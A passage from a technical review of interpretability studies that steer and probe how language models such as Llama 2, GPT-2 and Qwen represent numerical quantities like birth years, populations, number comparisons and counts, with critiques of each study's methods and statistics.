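Heinzerling and Inui used the PLS directions they had fitted for each property. For a direction $u_k$, they made a series of pushes $\alpha_s u_k$, varying $\alpha_s$ from a negative to a positive limit in 80 steps. They set the limits using the training entities, so that the pushes covered the range of these entities' positions along the direction.

They then took 100 entities outside the training set. For each one, they asked the model a question such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?", added a push to its hidden states, and recorded the number it gave. They repeated this for every push size and computed the Spearman correlation between push size and answer.

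A rough search with birth years in Llama 2 7B showed the strongest effect 20 to 40% of the way through the layers, at the name's last token and the token after it. For every property and model, the experiments changed the activations at five layers centred 30% of the way through, because later layers can partly undo a change made at only one. At each of these layers, they changed up to four tokens: the name's last token, up to two before it and one after.

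These pushes may be larger than they look. Each push adds to the position a name already has along the direction, so a large one can move the name well outside the range of the training entities. The residual stream also carries each layer's addition forward, so additions at five layers could total as much as five times the nominal push.

### Karl Popper and Zittau

The table shows some of Llama 2 13B's answers about Karl Popper's birth year and the population of Zittau, a German town. The pushes are scaled so that the largest is 1.

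| Push | Popper, component 5 | Popper, component 1 | Zittau, component 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1880 | 1815 | 12,000 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 1902 | 1902 | 10 million |
| 0.2 | 1929 | 1902 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.4 | 1957 | 1932 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 1964 | 1932 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.8 | 2012 | 1941 | 7.5 billion |
| 1.0 | 2012 | 1941 | 7.5 billion |

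The direction that best matches the model's answers across people is not always the best one to push along. Pushing along component 5 moves the birth year the model gives for Popper from 1902 up to 2012 in one direction and down to 1880 in the other, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. The first component covaries most with birth year, but pushing along it changes the answer less regularly. Pushes between −0.4 and −0.7 make the model answer 1619, and stronger pushes raise the year to 1888 and then lower it to 1815, though the correlation is still 0.91. Along component 6, the correlation is only 0.39, and the year never rises above 1929.

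Zittau's correlation is also 0.98, although the model ends up giving the town the population of the Earth.

### Plateaus, jumps and favoured numbers

Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the jumps come from tokenization and from numbers that are common in the training text, such as 1.3 billion for China and 7.5 billion for the world. They did not investigate further, but a simple model shows how common numbers can produce this pattern. Suppose each candidate answer $j$ has a score that changes steadily with the push,

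$$s_j(\alpha) = a_j + b_j\alpha$$

and the model gives the answer with the highest score. The starting score $a_j$ is high for numbers that are common or fit the entity, and $b_j$ is higher for larger numbers. In this toy example, $b_j$ is a tenth of the number of years after 1902:

| Candidate | Starting score | Gain per unit of push | Pushes at which it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 | 5 | 0 | below 0.37 |
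| 1910 | 1 | 0.8 | none |
| 1929 | 4 | 2.7 | 0.37 to 0.71 |
| 1957 | 2 | 5.5 | above 0.71 |

The scores change smoothly, but the answer stays at 1902, then jumps to 1929 and later to 1957. The year 1910 never appears because its starting score is too low. Certain years also recur in real answers. For Popper, 1929 appears along three of the six components that Heinzerling and Inui show.

The way the model writes numbers also makes its answers jump under steering. Llama 2 writes a year one digit at a time, so steering that changes the second digit moves the answer to another century. For large populations, the model switches from writing out every digit, as in "40,000", to using a word, as in "10 million", and that word multiplies the answer by a million.

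Heinzerling and Inui infer from the pattern of jumps that activation space is not linear in this direction. The toy example weakens that inference, because its answers jump even though its scores are perfectly linear in the push. Recording the probabilities of all candidate numbers, instead of only the model's answer, would show whether the underlying change is smooth.

### Steady order without calibration

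Even a monotone steering direction may not be calibrated, which would mean that one can predict from the size of the push how far the answer will move. The Spearman correlation measures only the order of the answers, and it is lenient even about that. If the answers form $m$ plateaus of equal length in the right order, then

$$\rho = \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{m^2}}$$

which is 0.87 for two plateaus and 0.94 for three. A direction that did nothing but switch the model from one year to a later one, halfway through the range, would score higher than the 0.84 that birth years averaged in Llama 2 13B.

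The location of the jumps matters too. With a single jump that leaves a share $q$ of the steps on one side,

$$\rho = \sqrt{3q(1-q)}$$

so a jump 17% of the way through the range gives 0.65, without a single answer out of order. A low score can therefore mean that the answers moved back and forth or that they jumped early and then stayed put.

Calibration would also bear on the question of linear and logarithmic scales. Suppose the model reads a quantity $q$ from its position on a linear or a logarithmic scale with slope $b$. A push of $\delta$ then gives, respectively,

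$$q' = q + \frac{\delta}{b} \qquad \text{or} \qquad q' = q\,e^{\delta/b}$$

On a linear scale equal pushes would add equal amounts, and on a logarithmic scale they would multiply the answer by equal factors.

The model's answers for Zittau fit neither pattern. The stated population grows by a factor of 187,500 from no push to the full positive push, which would be about 3.4 for each tenth of the way if the factors were equal. Instead, it grows by a factor of 250 in the first tenth and 130 in the second, then jumps once more by a factor of 5.8 later on. The whole range of negative pushes reduces it by a factor of only 3.3. These are rounded answers for one town and one steering direction, so they cannot settle what scale the model uses. The years stated for Popper cover too short a range to distinguish the scales.

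Heinzerling and Inui did not test for equal ratios, and neither did the later steering studies of dates and ages discussed below. Such a test would need quantities that span several powers of ten. It would also need the probabilities of all the answers, because a model's preference for round numbers could otherwise hide a smooth change.

### Why elevation is easy to steer

The properties that a probe predicts best differ from those that respond most regularly to steering. For Llama 2 13B, the table compares the regression's best $R^2$ with the average correlation between steering strength and the model's answer.

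| Property | Reading, R² | Steering, ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Population | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.55 |

The score for the year a person started work, a property Heinzerling and Inui added for these experiments, was 0.90. They take the low scores for longitude and population as a sign that the model encodes these properties less well. Longitude may score low partly because its scale wraps around at 180 degrees. Early jumps like Zittau's would lower the population score even if the answers never fell.

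Elevation is the puzzling case. Part of the explanation may be that some errors lower $R^2$ but hardly affect the direction. If the model partly guesses the elevations of towns, its answers contain noise that no probe can predict from the name. Suppose this noise accounts for 57% of the variance and is unrelated to the name's hidden state. Then even a perfect probe has an $R^2$ of only 0.43, but with enough examples the noise averages out and the regression still finds the right direction.

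The hidden states of the town names may instead contain little about elevation, and the push may work through something more general. If the direction partly represents "a large number is coming", pushing along it would raise the stated elevation even though the names of high and low towns barely differ along it. The side effects on other properties make this plausible.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, by contrast, a probe fitted birth years closely, but steering along its direction barely changed the predicted year. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a similar gap for yes-or-no concepts. At a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, five families of facts were present in the hidden states but not aligned with the model's output, and steering had no effect. Across 24 families of concepts, alignment with the output correlated with steering strength at 0.72 to 0.87. A high reading score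 is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for strong steering.

### Side effects on other quantities

Heinzerling and Inui tested whether the directions are specific by pushing along the direction for one property while asking the model about another. They did this for all pairs of nine properties and averaged the correlations over 100 entities per property.

| Model | Same property | Other properties |
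|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 ± 0.12 | 0.53 ± 0.11 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.85 ± 0.07 | 0.58 ± 0.18 |

In the smaller model, steering changed unrelated answers almost as consistently as the intended one. The gap was wider in the larger model. The average correlation of 0.85 is hard to reconcile with the scores for individual properties. Nine correlations that average 0.85 and include 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude must have a standard deviation of at least 0.13, so ±0.07 is too small if it is a standard deviation. The two sets of figures probably come from different calculations.

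Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the 7B model represents the properties in a shared subspace for generic ranges from small to large, which it turns into years, metres or inhabitants depending on the question. On this account, the 13B model combines the shared subspace with more specific ones. They also point out that the properties are related. People die within a lifespan of their birth, more people live in the northern hemisphere, and high places tend to have fewer inhabitants. Pushing the birth year moved death years with a correlation of 0.68 in the larger model, which is arguably what should happen if the model keeps a person's dates consistent.

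Real relations between the quantities can't explain most of the side effects, though. Towns have no year of birth, so no real relation would make a birth-year push raise a town's latitude or population. If the side effects reflected real relations, a push towards higher elevations should also lower the stated populations, and some of the 72 pairs should have clearly negative correlations. But the correlations average 0.53 and 0.58, with such small spreads that negative values are unlikely. A shared small-to-large direction better explains why the side effects are consistently positive.

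Two gaps weaken this conclusion. First, Heinzerling and Inui did not report pushes along random directions, which would show how much correlation a push of this size produces by itself. Second, a push that moves birth years by a century and latitudes by two degrees could score equally well on both, so 0.53 does not mean the side effects were nearly as large as the intended ones. Heinzerling and Inui also leave open whether a shared push would change an elevation by the same number as a birth year or by an amount typical of elevations.

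*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) offers indirect support for a general direction of this kind. The study built a steering direction from instructions to produce a large quantity, without any words about risk. This direction changed the model's risk-taking behaviour more than the direction built from instructions to take risks. Directions built from bare numerals hardly aligned with the risk directions, at 0.03 to 0.15, so the effect apparently came from the instruction to give a large amount rather than from the representation of a number in the text. If a task measures risk by the size of the model's number, such a direction could raise the score without affecting anything like an attitude to risk.

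### Space and time neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark intervened on a much smaller part of the model. They identified neurons whose weights resemble those of their date and location probes, and they call these time neurons and space neurons. One time neuron, in layer 19 of Llama 2 7B, has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

They gave the model sentences that end just before the decade, of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19". At every token, they fixed the neuron's activation at a chosen value $a^*$ in place of its normal value $a$. Since a neuron adds its output weights $w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, this amounts to

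$$h' = h + (a^* - a)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

which is steering along one fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the token. They varied $a^*$ and tracked the five most probable next tokens. For a famous song, a film and a book, changing this one neuron was enough to change the predicted decade. They ran the same test on nine arbitrary neurons from the same layer for comparison.

The test is narrow because the prompt already gives the century, leaving the model only one digit to choose. The comparison neurons may also have smaller output weights or a different normal range of activation, which would make fixing them at the same values a weaker or less natural intervention.

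Gurnee and Tegmark also set neurons to zero and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, these were mostly phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in", where the next word is "Europe". For another, they were mostly descriptions of climate, which depends on location without stating it. The results for the time neurons are less clear. In only two of the ten worst passages for the neuron in layer 19 did the model have to predict part of a year. In most of the others, it had to predict the title of a song or album, often after a release date or a phrase like "third studio album". The neuron may help the model use the date to recall a title, or it may respond to pop music as well as to time.

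*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) gives another reason for caution about single neurons. It studied neurons that affect which number Qwen3-4B chooses when several are acceptable. Patching one neuron had opposite effects in differently worded prompts, and these nearly cancelled in the average. The study then shifted two neurons by fixed amounts and compared each with a random neuron from the same layer, scaled to change the residual stream by an equal amount. This comparison is fairer than one that fixes every neuron at the same value, but one control per neuron is very few.

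*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) steered a model with year-specific features from transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a feed-forward block using features that are mostly inactive. Amplifying these features fivefold shifted probabilities by only 0.002 to 0.011, while removing features had clear effects. The study suggests that the model stores the year redundantly, so strengthening a few features cannot override the rest. The original time phrase also remained in the prompt, which may have limited the shift.

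### Straight and curved paths

A push along one straight direction can ask for a later year but not for a particular year. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, tried to reach specific years by following a curve. He used the songs, films and books from Gurnee and Tegmark's data and Llama 2 7B. For each layer, he fitted a smooth curve $\hat\phi(z)$ in three dimensions that passes through the average position of works from each year $z$. He then added a vector from this curve to the hidden state at the last token of a title:

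$$h' = h + 100\,\hat\phi(z)$$

The bend can allow a push to favour the target year over all others. Suppose a push toward year $z$ raises the score of each candidate year $y$ by the inner product of $\hat\phi(y)$ and $\hat\phi(z)$. If the years lie on a straight line centred on the average year $\bar{y}$, the gain is proportional to $(y - \bar{y})(z - \bar{y})$. A push toward any year after the average then raises the latest year's score the most, and a push toward the average has no effect. If the years lie along an arc, with year $y$ at angle $\theta_y$, the gain is proportional to $\cos(\theta_y - \theta_z)$, which is largest when $y = z$.

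Modell tested 1,400 works, 200 from each decade, with targets from 1950 to 2020. He measured the probability that the model gives a year within two years of the target, which is much closer to a test of calibration than a rank correlation is. Steering had some success, but its strength and the best layer depended heavily on the target year. It hardly reduced the chance that the model answered with a year, except for targets in the 1950s. Modell compared the steered model only with the unsteered model, not with steering along random curves or directions.

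The effect peaked at layers 8 and 14, fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. Heinzerling and Inui's search also favoured early layers, and Cacioli found a similar drop for questions that compare numbers. For names, this is probably because attention has to carry the year from the title to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer, and changing the title's hidden state after that is too late to affect the answer.

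Steering can still work in late layers if it changes the state from which the model predicts its answer. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered ages at layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B as it answered questions such as "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" They averaged the hidden states for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through these averages. Then they replaced the model's hidden state with 50 points between two ages, either in a straight line or along the curve.

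On the straight path, probability jumped between non-adjacent ages, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any age. On the curved path, probability moved through the ages in order. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the model's outputs strayed from the ones it gives without intervention, which totalled 13.49 for straight paths and 5.21 for curved ones.

The way the curve is constructed partly guarantees its success, because it passes through the average state for every age and each of those states normally produces that age. Distances along the curve also correlated at 0.999 with distances along a matching curve through the model's outputs, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances. This result is also weaker than it looks, because the distance along any curve that visits the ages in order grows with the difference in age. Distances along two such curves would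 therefore correlate strongly even if the curves had very different shapes.

Their reverse test avoids this problem. They searched for hidden states that produce a chosen sequence of outputs, without requiring these states to lie on the curve. For ages, the resulting path matched the curve with an $R^2$ of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line. This suggests the curve captures something about how the model produces ages, but the match is looser than for weekdays, months and letters, where $R^2$ was 0.75 to 0.78.

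*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a model's estimate of the mean of a number distribution, with means from 300 to 700. Steering along a straight line produced outputs far from the expected distribution, while steering along a curve kept them closer. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), however, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues moved between average hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B and found smooth changes in, for example, how the model described a temperature. These findings are compatible if the steps were short, because a straight line between neighbouring values stays close to a curve, while a line from age 36 to age 91 can cut across it.

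Heinzerling and Inui thought that steering along one dimension was probably too simple, because their regression needed several components to predict a quantity well. Steering along a curved path gives better control over the answer but requires examples of every value along the path. When a model got a multiplication or division wrong, Štefánik and colleagues tried to steer it to the exact answer by mixing a hidden state with the periodic pattern of the correct number. This method selects a specific number and cannot simply make the answer somewhat larger.

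### Changing one answer but not others

Even a well-controlled change to the number a model states may not affect the model's other uses of that quantity. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used two methods to measure which year models treat as current. They asked the models directly, and they inferred the year from whether the models used past or future tense for events in different years. Without intervention, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the models' post-training data.

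Telling a model that it was a different year changed its direct answer about the year in 94.6% of cases, across 351 target years, but changed the year implied by its verb tenses in only 1.7%. Training on data with shifted years moved the implied year to the target in one of eight models. Edits to the weights could change either the stated year or the implied year, but an edit for one did not carry over to the other.

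These interventions changed prompts and weights, not hidden states, and the current year may be a special case because verb tense depends on it. The same check would still be useful for steered quantities. If steering makes the model say that Popper was born in 1957, it might also change the model's answers about when he died or whether he could have fought in the First World War. Heinzerling and Inui's result for death years is a first step. They leave open whether the model answers questions such as "Who was born earlier, Albert Einstein or Karl Popper?" using the two names' positions along the birth-year direction.

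## Interventions on questions about which number is larger

To answer "Was Albert Einstein born before Karl Popper?", a model has to compare two birth years without stating either. Suppose a probe finds a direction that encodes birth year at each name. The model may use that direction to compare the years. It may instead produce the encoding as a by-product and not use it in the comparison. Or it may compare the years using another part of the hidden state, with which the probe's direction is only correlated.

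A probe can score equally well in all three cases, so researchers have to intervene. They can push a hidden state along the direction, erase the direction, or replace the whole hidden state with one from a question about someone else. In the simplest case, the answers would respond like this:

| Role of the direction | Push along it | Erase it | Replace the whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | change | get worse | change |
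| By-product | stay the same | stay the same | stay the same |
| Copy | stay the same | stay the same | change |

Real results are less clear-cut because a probe's direction usually overlaps with the one the model uses. If $d$ is the probe's direction and $u$ is the model's, both unit vectors, a push of $\alpha$ along $d$ moves the hidden state by $\alpha(d \cdot u)$ along $u$. A large enough push along $d$ can therefore change answers even if the model doesn't use $d$ itself. Erasing a direction can mislead in the opposite way. If a model stores a year in two places, erasing one may not harm its answers, even if the model uses it.

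### Comparing birth years, death years and latitudes

*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) tests interventions on yes-or-no questions that compare two people or two places. The researchers took 5,000 entities from Wikidata, dropped those whose dates or latitudes the model got wrong, and paired the rest in 5,000 questions. Their main model was the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. With the best of ten wordings, it correctly answered 75.6% of the questions about births, 74.8% about deaths and 56.0% about latitudes.

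A five-component PLS regression fitted to the hidden states at the last tokens of the names had an $R^2$ above 0.8 for all three properties. The intervention shifted the second name's hidden state along the first PLS component and left the first name's unchanged.

For birth and death years, pushing along the magnitude direction changed clearly more answers than pushing in a random direction, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. Birth-year questions gave similar results in Mistral 7B, where the effect peaked around layer 11 and was gone by about layer 16, and in Qwen2.5 7B, where it peaked near layers 3 and 12. Pushes in later layers probably fail because attention has already carried the year to the end of the question, as seems to happen when models state a birth year.

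For latitude, the gap between the PLS direction and the random one was narrow. El-Shangiti and colleagues link this to the model's nearly random answers, and a rough calculation supports them. If a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/2$. The model's 56% accuracy on latitude therefore implies that it knows 12% of the answers, compared with 51% for births. Only about a fifth of its correct answers would then depend on latitude. Because the hidden states still encode latitude well, latitude is the best candidate for a by-product in this study.

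### What a changed answer shows

The measure counts every changed answer, regardless of direction. If the question is whether the first person was born before the second, moving the second person's birth to a later year should change "No" to "Yes" and leave "Yes" alone. An intervention that only made "Yes" more likely would have the same effect, and one that made the answers erratic would also raise the score. Qwen's accuracy was below 10% on four of the ten wordings of the birth question, far worse than guessing, so it must often have answered with something other than the required word. A changed output is therefore not always a switch between "Yes" and "No".

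If the push makes the model treat the second person as younger, it should also change the answer to the reversed question, "Was X born after Y?", from "Yes" to "No". Answers for pairs born close together should also flip at weaker pushes than answers for pairs born a century apart. El-Shangiti and colleagues report neither test, and they acknowledge that success depended heavily on the strength of the push, whose effect they did not explore fully.

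The push may also change the model's comparison of the two years instead of its representation of the second year. By the second name, the model has already processed the first and may have begun comparing them. For two years drawn at random from the same range, the second year has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ with whether it is the later one. A direction fitted to the second person's year can therefore capture part of the model's answer. Fitting the direction to both names weakens this effect but does not remove it. Pushing at the first name would avoid it, because the model has not yet processed the second.

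Fame could interfere in a similar way. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) tests whether models rely on popularity, order of mention or similarity between names when they compare entities. In one example, a model is asked whether the Breg or the Krka is the shorter river, and its reasoning partly cites the Krka's famous waterfalls and popularity with tourists. If a direction for birth year also encodes fame, pushing activations along it could change an answer by changing the encoded fame.

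The random control does not exclude these explanations. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any direction the model uses, while PLS tends to find directions along which hidden states vary a lot. A stricter control would be a direction unrelated to the year along which hidden states vary just as much. El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the model extracts both values and then compares them. Their results are evidence that the PLS direction has some influence on the answer, but weaker evidence about what the model compares.

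### Pushes at early and late layers

Cacioli trained a ridge probe to predict the logarithm of a number. He then pushed hidden states along the probe's direction at four strengths in 200 questions and compared the effect with that of ten random directions. His preregistered test used pairs of digits, on which both models were almost always right, and the result did not meet his criterion. He repeated the experiment with expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", which left more room for answers to change. In the results below, the later layer for each model is the one where distances between hidden states best matched a logarithmic scale.

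| | Llama, layer 5 | Llama, layer 23 | Mistral, layer 13 | Mistral, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in probability | 0.028 | 0.001 or 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Ratio to random directions | 4.07 | 1.22 | 2.85 | 2.29 |
| Response to stronger pushes | steady | flat | steady | flat |

The effect at Llama's layer 5 is specific but small. An average change of 2.8 percentage points would rarely reverse an answer unless the model gave the two answers nearly equal probability, and Llama answered 78.6% of these questions correctly before any intervention.

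For layer 23, Cacioli's table gives 0.001, but his text gives 0.011, against 0.009 for random directions. The values in the text match the ratio of 1.22, which slightly favours them, though values near 0.001 could also give that ratio before rounding. If 0.001 is correct, the push did almost nothing, whereas 0.011 would mean that layer 23 responded to pushes, but nearly as much to random ones as to those along the magnitude direction.

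Cacioli concludes that the comparison draws on early layers and that the clearer scale in late layers serves some other purpose, such as predicting text related to size. But if he pushed at the numbers' own tokens, late pushes could fail because attention had already moved the sizes elsewhere. Replacing the whole hidden state at the numbers' tokens would help test this explanation. If the answer still didn't change, the failure at layer 23 would be due to timing and would be weak evidence about the direction. The contrast is also weaker in Mistral, where the late push was still more than twice as effective as random pushes.

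The probe's direction is uncertain because 26 numbers cannot determine its 4,096 weights. At least 4,070 independent directions are at right angles to all 26 hidden states, so adding any of them to the weights would leave the probe's predictions for those states unchanged. Cacioli checked that the first principal component correlated with the logarithm at more than 0.80, which confirms that size is prominent in the hidden states but not that the probe found the direction the model uses. He also trained the probe on numerals in short sentences, so its direction may fit "three dozen" poorly. A better direction might have a larger effect at either layer.

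### Accurate classifiers and inaccurate answers

The classifiers that Yuchi and colleagues trained to pick the larger number in mixed-notation questions were far more accurate than the models' own answers. The models answered from prompts that included one worked example, while the classifiers used hidden states from prompts without it. The last two columns of the table come from a later step in which Yuchi and colleagues trained the models themselves. All values are percentages of correct answers on 1,600 test questions.

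| Model | Answers | Classifier | Answers after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.81 | 95.62 | 86.69 | 89.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.19 | 97.38 | 84.06 | 95.19 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.81 | 98.44 | 94.44 | 94.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.06 | 94.81 | 96.44 | 95.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.00 | 96.44 | 95.69 | 99.31 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.44 | 93.50 | 87.75 | 90.25 |
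| Qwen3 8B | 70.00 | 98.88 | 96.19 | 99.00 |

The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation, so the low scores do not mean that they cannot compare numbers. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the number in one position, regardless of the values. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the worked example, Llama 2 switched to the other position. More examples helped all the models, though going beyond about five added little. Even with more examples, the small models stayed near chance on pairs that differed by less than about 7%.

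A good classifier also doesn't prove that the model has compared the numbers. Suppose the final hidden state contains both logarithms along perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ of length one:

$$h = u\log a + v\log b \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad h \cdot (u - v) = \log\frac{a}{b}$$

The classifier can then do the comparison itself by learning the weights $u - v$. But the four models whose classifiers beat the probes for the ratio may have computed something closer to the answer to which number is larger.

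Training also accounts for much of the gap. The classifiers were trained on 8,000 questions, while the models were given one example. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same 8,000 questions, their average accuracy rose from 57.33% to 91.61%, close to the classifiers' average of 96.44%.

### Adding the classifier to training

To test whether better internal representations cause better answers, Yuchi and colleagues added the classifier's error to the usual loss for predicting text:

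$$L = L_{\text{text}} + 0.02\,L_{\text{classifier}}$$

The classifier read the hidden states 90% of the way through the layers, so reducing its error also changed the model's earlier layers. Average accuracy rose from 91.61% to 94.83%, a 38% reduction in errors. About half of this gain comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The other six models gained 1.9 points on average, though one of them, Llama 3.1, lost 0.63 points. That loss is 10 questions out of 1,600 and could easily be due to chance.

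Yuchi and colleagues write that better knowledge causally leads to better generation. The added loss changed the models, but it also meant they were trained on the correct answer twice, once as text and once as a label. The gain may come from this extra practice rather than from a clearer representation of size.

Yuchi and colleagues tried a more direct test of magnitude directions by adding a loss for predicting each number's logarithm. It did not improve the answers, probably because the predicted logarithms were already very accurate on the synthetic questions. They note that they did not change hidden states while a model was answering. The experiment therefore shows that training a model to encode internally which number is larger can help it answer, but not whether the original models used the directions that the probes found.

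### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2

A different approach is to trace which parts of a model perform the comparison and then examine what passes between them. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, did this for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. They gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. If the start year ends in $s$ and the model gives the ending $y$ a probability $p(y)$, their score is

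$$D = \sum_{y > s} p(y) - \sum_{y \le s} p(y)$$

GPT-2 scored 0.817 on 10,000 such sentences, where 1 is perfect.

Hanna and colleagues looked for the components responsible by replacing the activations on selected connections inside the model with those from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. A component that normally raises the probability of years after 1732 then does so for years after 1701, and the score falls. They found that several attention heads in layers 5 to 9 bring the start year to the end of the sentence, where feed-forward blocks in the last layers raise the probability of later years. Blocks 9 and 10 do this for all later years, and block 11 for roughly the next 50. Together, these components are called a circuit. GPT-2 still scored 0.727 when only the circuit received the true start year, but the score fell to −0.366 when everything except the circuit received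 it.

The input to these blocks looks like a magnitude representation, because the start years lie in order along a curve on its first two principal components. Yet when Hanna and colleagues removed the dimensions found with PCA, performance hardly changed. They also erased the year from the output of the attention heads using LEACE, a method that removes the information a linear probe could use to predict a chosen variable. The score fell only to 0.647.

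These results suggest that the visible order is at least partly a copy of what GPT-2 uses. The order may still play a role, because the score fell after the erasure. Erasing linear information also doesn't remove everything about the year. If the method treats the year as a single number, it removes only one direction, and separate features for particular years or decades would largely remain.

The feed-forward blocks could work from such features. A neuron $j$ has an activation $a_j(s)$ that depends on the start year, and it adds a fixed pattern $r_j(y)$ to the scores of the possible end years:

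$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_j a_j(s)\,r_j(y)$$

A single neuron can't compute greater-than, because changing the start year changes only the strength of the neuron's pattern, while the correct cutoff has to move with the year. The ten most important of block 10's 3,072 neurons together produce a rough cutoff in the right place. Hanna and colleagues can't rule out that this combined output is a lookup table of which years follow which.

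The circuit also works beyond dates of wars, recovering 88.9% of performance on sentences about a price that "ranges from $17YY to $17", where YY stands for two digits. But GPT-2 also used the circuit when the correct answer was a smaller number, as in sentences that give the end year first and leave the model to predict the start year. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorization and general arithmetic.

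### Searching for directions that change the answer

Later studies searched for directions by their effect on the answer rather than by how well they predict a quantity. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) gave Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, a price-tagging game and described four procedures that would each solve it through intermediate steps. It then trained a rotation of the hidden states so that swapping some of the rotated dimensions between two prompts would change the answer as a procedure predicts. This amounts to searching for a place where the model stores a yes-or-no intermediate result.

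*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* applied a search of this type to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the task of naming the larger of two numbers. The hidden states at the first number lay along a curve ordered by size, but their largest principal component did not control the answer. The search found another direction that controlled it. Replacing the hidden state's coordinate along that direction alone changed the answer as predicted in 94% of cases on new pairs of two-digit numbers.

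For example, the researchers took the coordinate for 99 from a question about 99 and 61 and put it into a question about 12 and 61. The model answered 12. It treated the first number as the larger one but still copied the number written there. This is stronger evidence than a count of changed answers, because the substituted coordinate predicts which number the model will choose. The substitution also happens before the model has read the second number, so it can't be altering a comparison the model has already made. At the second number, the search found a direction that partly encoded the result of the comparison, so the researchers used the first principal component there instead.

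The study also traces how Qwen combines the two numbers. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second, where the hidden state then contains

$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

The directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ are almost at right angles, with a cosine of −0.08, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ can be nonlinear. The two directions span a plane that represents both numbers, and moving the hidden state within this plane changes the answer where one would expect. Neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results into one. Freezing 12 of these neurons made changes on the plane affect the answer much less.

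A straight line across the plane separates the cases where the first number is larger from the others. A linear classifier could therefore recover the right answer before the neurons have compared the numbers, and Yuchi and colleagues' classifiers don't rule this out.

When comparing three numbers, Qwen also stores a yes-or-no value at the second and third numbers for whether each is the largest so far. An attention head near the end of the computation appears to combine these values. Changing one number's direction in these three-number questions usually did not flip the answer, so the researchers measured smaller shifts in the candidate answers' scores.

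The directions may encode only the tens digit rather than the whole number. Qwen processes numbers one digit at a time, and the two numbers in every pair used for the interventions had different first digits, so the tens digit was enough to choose the larger one. The search for directions can also overfit. With 16 examples, it found a direction that worked on all of them but on only 69% of new ones, so the researchers used 128. They claim only that changing these directions is sufficient to change the answer, since Qwen might still compare numbers correctly in another way if the directions were removed.

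## Interventions on running counts

In a comparison question, each number either appears in the text or belongs to a name that the model knows from training. In a counting task, the model has to build up the total itself. If a prompt lists 37 copies of the letter "a", separated by commas, the number 37 does not appear in the prompt and every copy is the same. Counting is therefore a good test of whether models use the quantities that probes decode from them.

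Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models sequences of this kind. A typical model counted exactly up to some length, then lost count over a narrow range of lengths. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. They also examined the internals of six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, most of them much larger than the models in other studies of magnitude.

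### Edits at the final token

At four depths, Dai and Fan recorded the hidden state at the prompt's last token, where the model begins its answer. A linear probe predicted counts left out of its training with an $R^2$ between 0.94 and 0.999 at every depth of every model. For sequences within the model's limit, rounding the prediction from the best depth gave the exact count 69 to 96% of the time.

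Moving the state along the probe's direction left the answer unchanged at essentially every depth in every model. Weak pushes don't explain this result, since in one model a push equivalent to 20 items moved the last layer's state by 57% of the distance between two real count states. Only gpt-oss-120b's answers changed, at its last two tested layers, where extreme pushes sometimes produced the same wrong number regardless of the target.

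They also combined the last-layer states from two prompts with different counts. Let $h_A$ be the state from the prompt that the model is answering, $h_B$ the state from the other prompt, and $d$ the probe's direction, scaled to length one.

| State at the final token | Formula | Does the model give B's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| B's whole state | $h_B$ | yes, in 20 of 20 trials per model |
| B's state with A's count reading | $h_B + ((h_A - h_B)\cdot d)\,d$ | about as often |
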